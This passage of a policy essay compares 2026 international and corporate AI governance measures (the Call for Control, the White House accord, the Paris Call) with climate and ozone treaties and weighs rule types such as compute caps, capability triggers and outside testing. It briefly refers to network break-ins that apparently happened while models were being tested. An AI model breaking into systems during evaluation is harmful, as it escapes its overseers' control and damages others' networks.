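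Other measures were already under way. In August the White House reviewed a voluntary framework for testing models with four AI companies. The framework had grown out of an executive order of 2 June (Goryachev 2026, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*), so the July attack did not prompt it.

None of these measures was a treaty. Wilkinson and colleagues could reply that the break-ins were too small, since they had in mind events such as frozen financial markets. That is reasonable, but their prediction can't be tested if every incident that fails to produce a treaty is judged too small afterward. They would need to say in advance how much damage counts as a crisis. Waiting for a crisis is also a poor plan if the first one large enough to produce a treaty does irreversible damage.

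### What did governments and companies agree to in 2026?

On 21 September, leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission issued a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They also asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together "when capability thresholds are crossed", but they did not specify any thresholds. The number of countries had reached 21 by the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

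Eight days later, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for all AI. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties.

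On 3 December the companies agreed on the first deadlines. As Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, they are to form their teams, hire auditors and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum internal standards are due a month later, when the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

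Both states and companies joined the Paris Call of 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, lists nine states, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. The declaration commits signatories to follow "rigorous safety standards", but national authorities set or recognise those standards, so they may differ from country to country. Developers promise to disclose known risks, to be able to shut down models under their control, and to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

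The French and Dutch versions of the declaration list verification among the urgent priorities, while the Canadian version omits the word. The difference has little practical effect, because no version specifies who would verify what. On serious incidents, the signatories recognise the value of sharing information and exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

Two further proposals followed. On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). A week later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 G20 presidency. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line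 in the sand*, November 2026).

| Text | Status | Measured limit on AI | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, 21 September | Appeal by political leaders | None | United States, China |
| White House accord, 29 September | Voluntary pledge by six companies | None | Microsoft, all Chinese companies |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Voluntary declaration by states and companies | None | United States, China, Google, Meta |
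| UN Secretary-General's call, 23 November | Proposal | None | Not yet open for signature |
| Manchester Compact, 30 November | Proposal for 2027 | None | Not yet open for signature |

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the Paris discussions, but the United States did not sign the declaration. CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the declaration was too weak to be effective.

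Google and Meta accepted outside auditors in Washington but did not sign in Paris, where the promise of outside testing was weaker. The danger was equally hard to measure in both cities, so that difficulty is unlikely to explain the difference. The American government also stayed out of a declaration that would have required very little of it, so better measurement alone may not persuade it to accept a limit.

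China's absence may not be permanent. *Notes from the other existential risk* points out that China helped to block agreement at the Copenhagen climate summit in 2009 but now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels. In between, clean energy became a profitable industry for China, while climate scientists measured nothing that made its position untenable. This is another reason to think that substitutes matter more than measurements.

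### Which rules need a measured threat?

Some people who work on climate governance want to bring two features of the Montreal Protocol to AI. They would make capability thresholds legally binding, so a company could not release a model above a threshold until it met set conditions. They would also penalize states that stay out or leave, for example by restricting their market access, because the United States could leave the Paris Agreement without penalty.

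They concede that tests of AI go out of date quickly. A treaty could allow for this by naming an ability, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help, and letting experts replace outdated tests. But the experts would still have to agree on whether a model had the ability, and the Montreal Protocol, which limited production, offers no precedent for that. A threshold applied only at release also wouldn't cover what models do during testing, which is when the 2026 break-ins happened.

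A threshold can mislead the public as well. Many people came to see 1.5 °C as a cliff edge, and when 2024 became the first full year above it, climate campaigners had to explain that it was not too late to act. If AI models passed an official danger level without obvious harm, people might take the next level less seriously.

The proposal to make it expensive for states to stay out has none of these problems, because anyone can see which states have joined. Other rules also require less knowledge of the danger than a threshold does.

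| Rule | What states must agree on | Use against diffuse risks |
|---|---|---|
| Cap, such as a limit on training compute | A quantity to count and a maximum | Little, because it restricts good and bad uses alike |
| Trigger, such as a halt when a model passes a test | A measure of danger and a level | Some, if based on outcomes such as employment |
| Advance notice of large training runs | Which runs to report | Little |
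| Incident reports | What counts as a serious incident | Little, because there may be no incident |
| Outside testing | Access for the testers | Some, for effects on individual users |
| Regular figures on use and outcomes | Common categories | The most |

Governments can choose a cap by compromise, as they did in Montreal. But the link between compute and capability keeps changing, so they would need to keep measuring the danger to know when to revise the cap. A trigger needs that measurement from the start.

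Advance notice, incident reports and outside testing require definitions and access, but states do not have to agree on a level of danger. These measures are easy to accept because they do not limit anything, like the promises states made after Chernobyl. They could still produce the records and common methods that a later limit would need.

Outside testing becomes a trigger if a bad result can stop a release. The American framework lets companies voluntarily submit models for government testing up to 30 days before release, and Goryachev reports that the threshold is classified. Secrecy may be sensible if publishing the threshold would reveal what the government fears most, but it prevents other countries from adopting or checking the threshold.

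Most of these rules do little about diffuse risks. Outside testing might reveal effects on individual users, but not what happens when a whole generation uses AI. Regular figures on use, jobs and well-being would be more informative, though they arrive late. A requirement to publish them would be closer to the climate treaties than to the Montreal Protocol. Route Fifty's *AI is moving fast. Climate policy provides valuable lessons* (2025) says that there is not yet proof that climate governance can meaningfully cut emissions, but that it has kept the world's attention on uncertain risks for three decades. Such lasting attention may be worth more for a slow change in how people work or learn than for a model that could become dangerous within a year.

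States will make declarations about diffuse harms that nobody has measured well. On 10 November dozens of countries backed a separate declaration on protecting children from AI, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). Nine countries were then listed on the Paris Call. Children are sympathetic victims, and protecting them does not oblige a country to give up a military advantage. The public may also care more about everyday harms. *Notes from the other existential risk* cites an Anthropic survey in which 64% of people were concerned about job losses and 27% about AI acting against human intentions.

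Governments can also reduce the damage without knowing how much of it AI caused. The Resources article recommends wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost income when displaced workers have to accept lower pay. An insurer can pay a former accountant without deciding whether software, a recession or a foreign competitor took the job. A country can do this without a treaty, but if it taxed AI companies to fund the insurance, it might fear losing them to a country that did not. Governments would then have a reason to agree on a common minimum tax, which they could base on company accounts instead of any measure of AI's harm.
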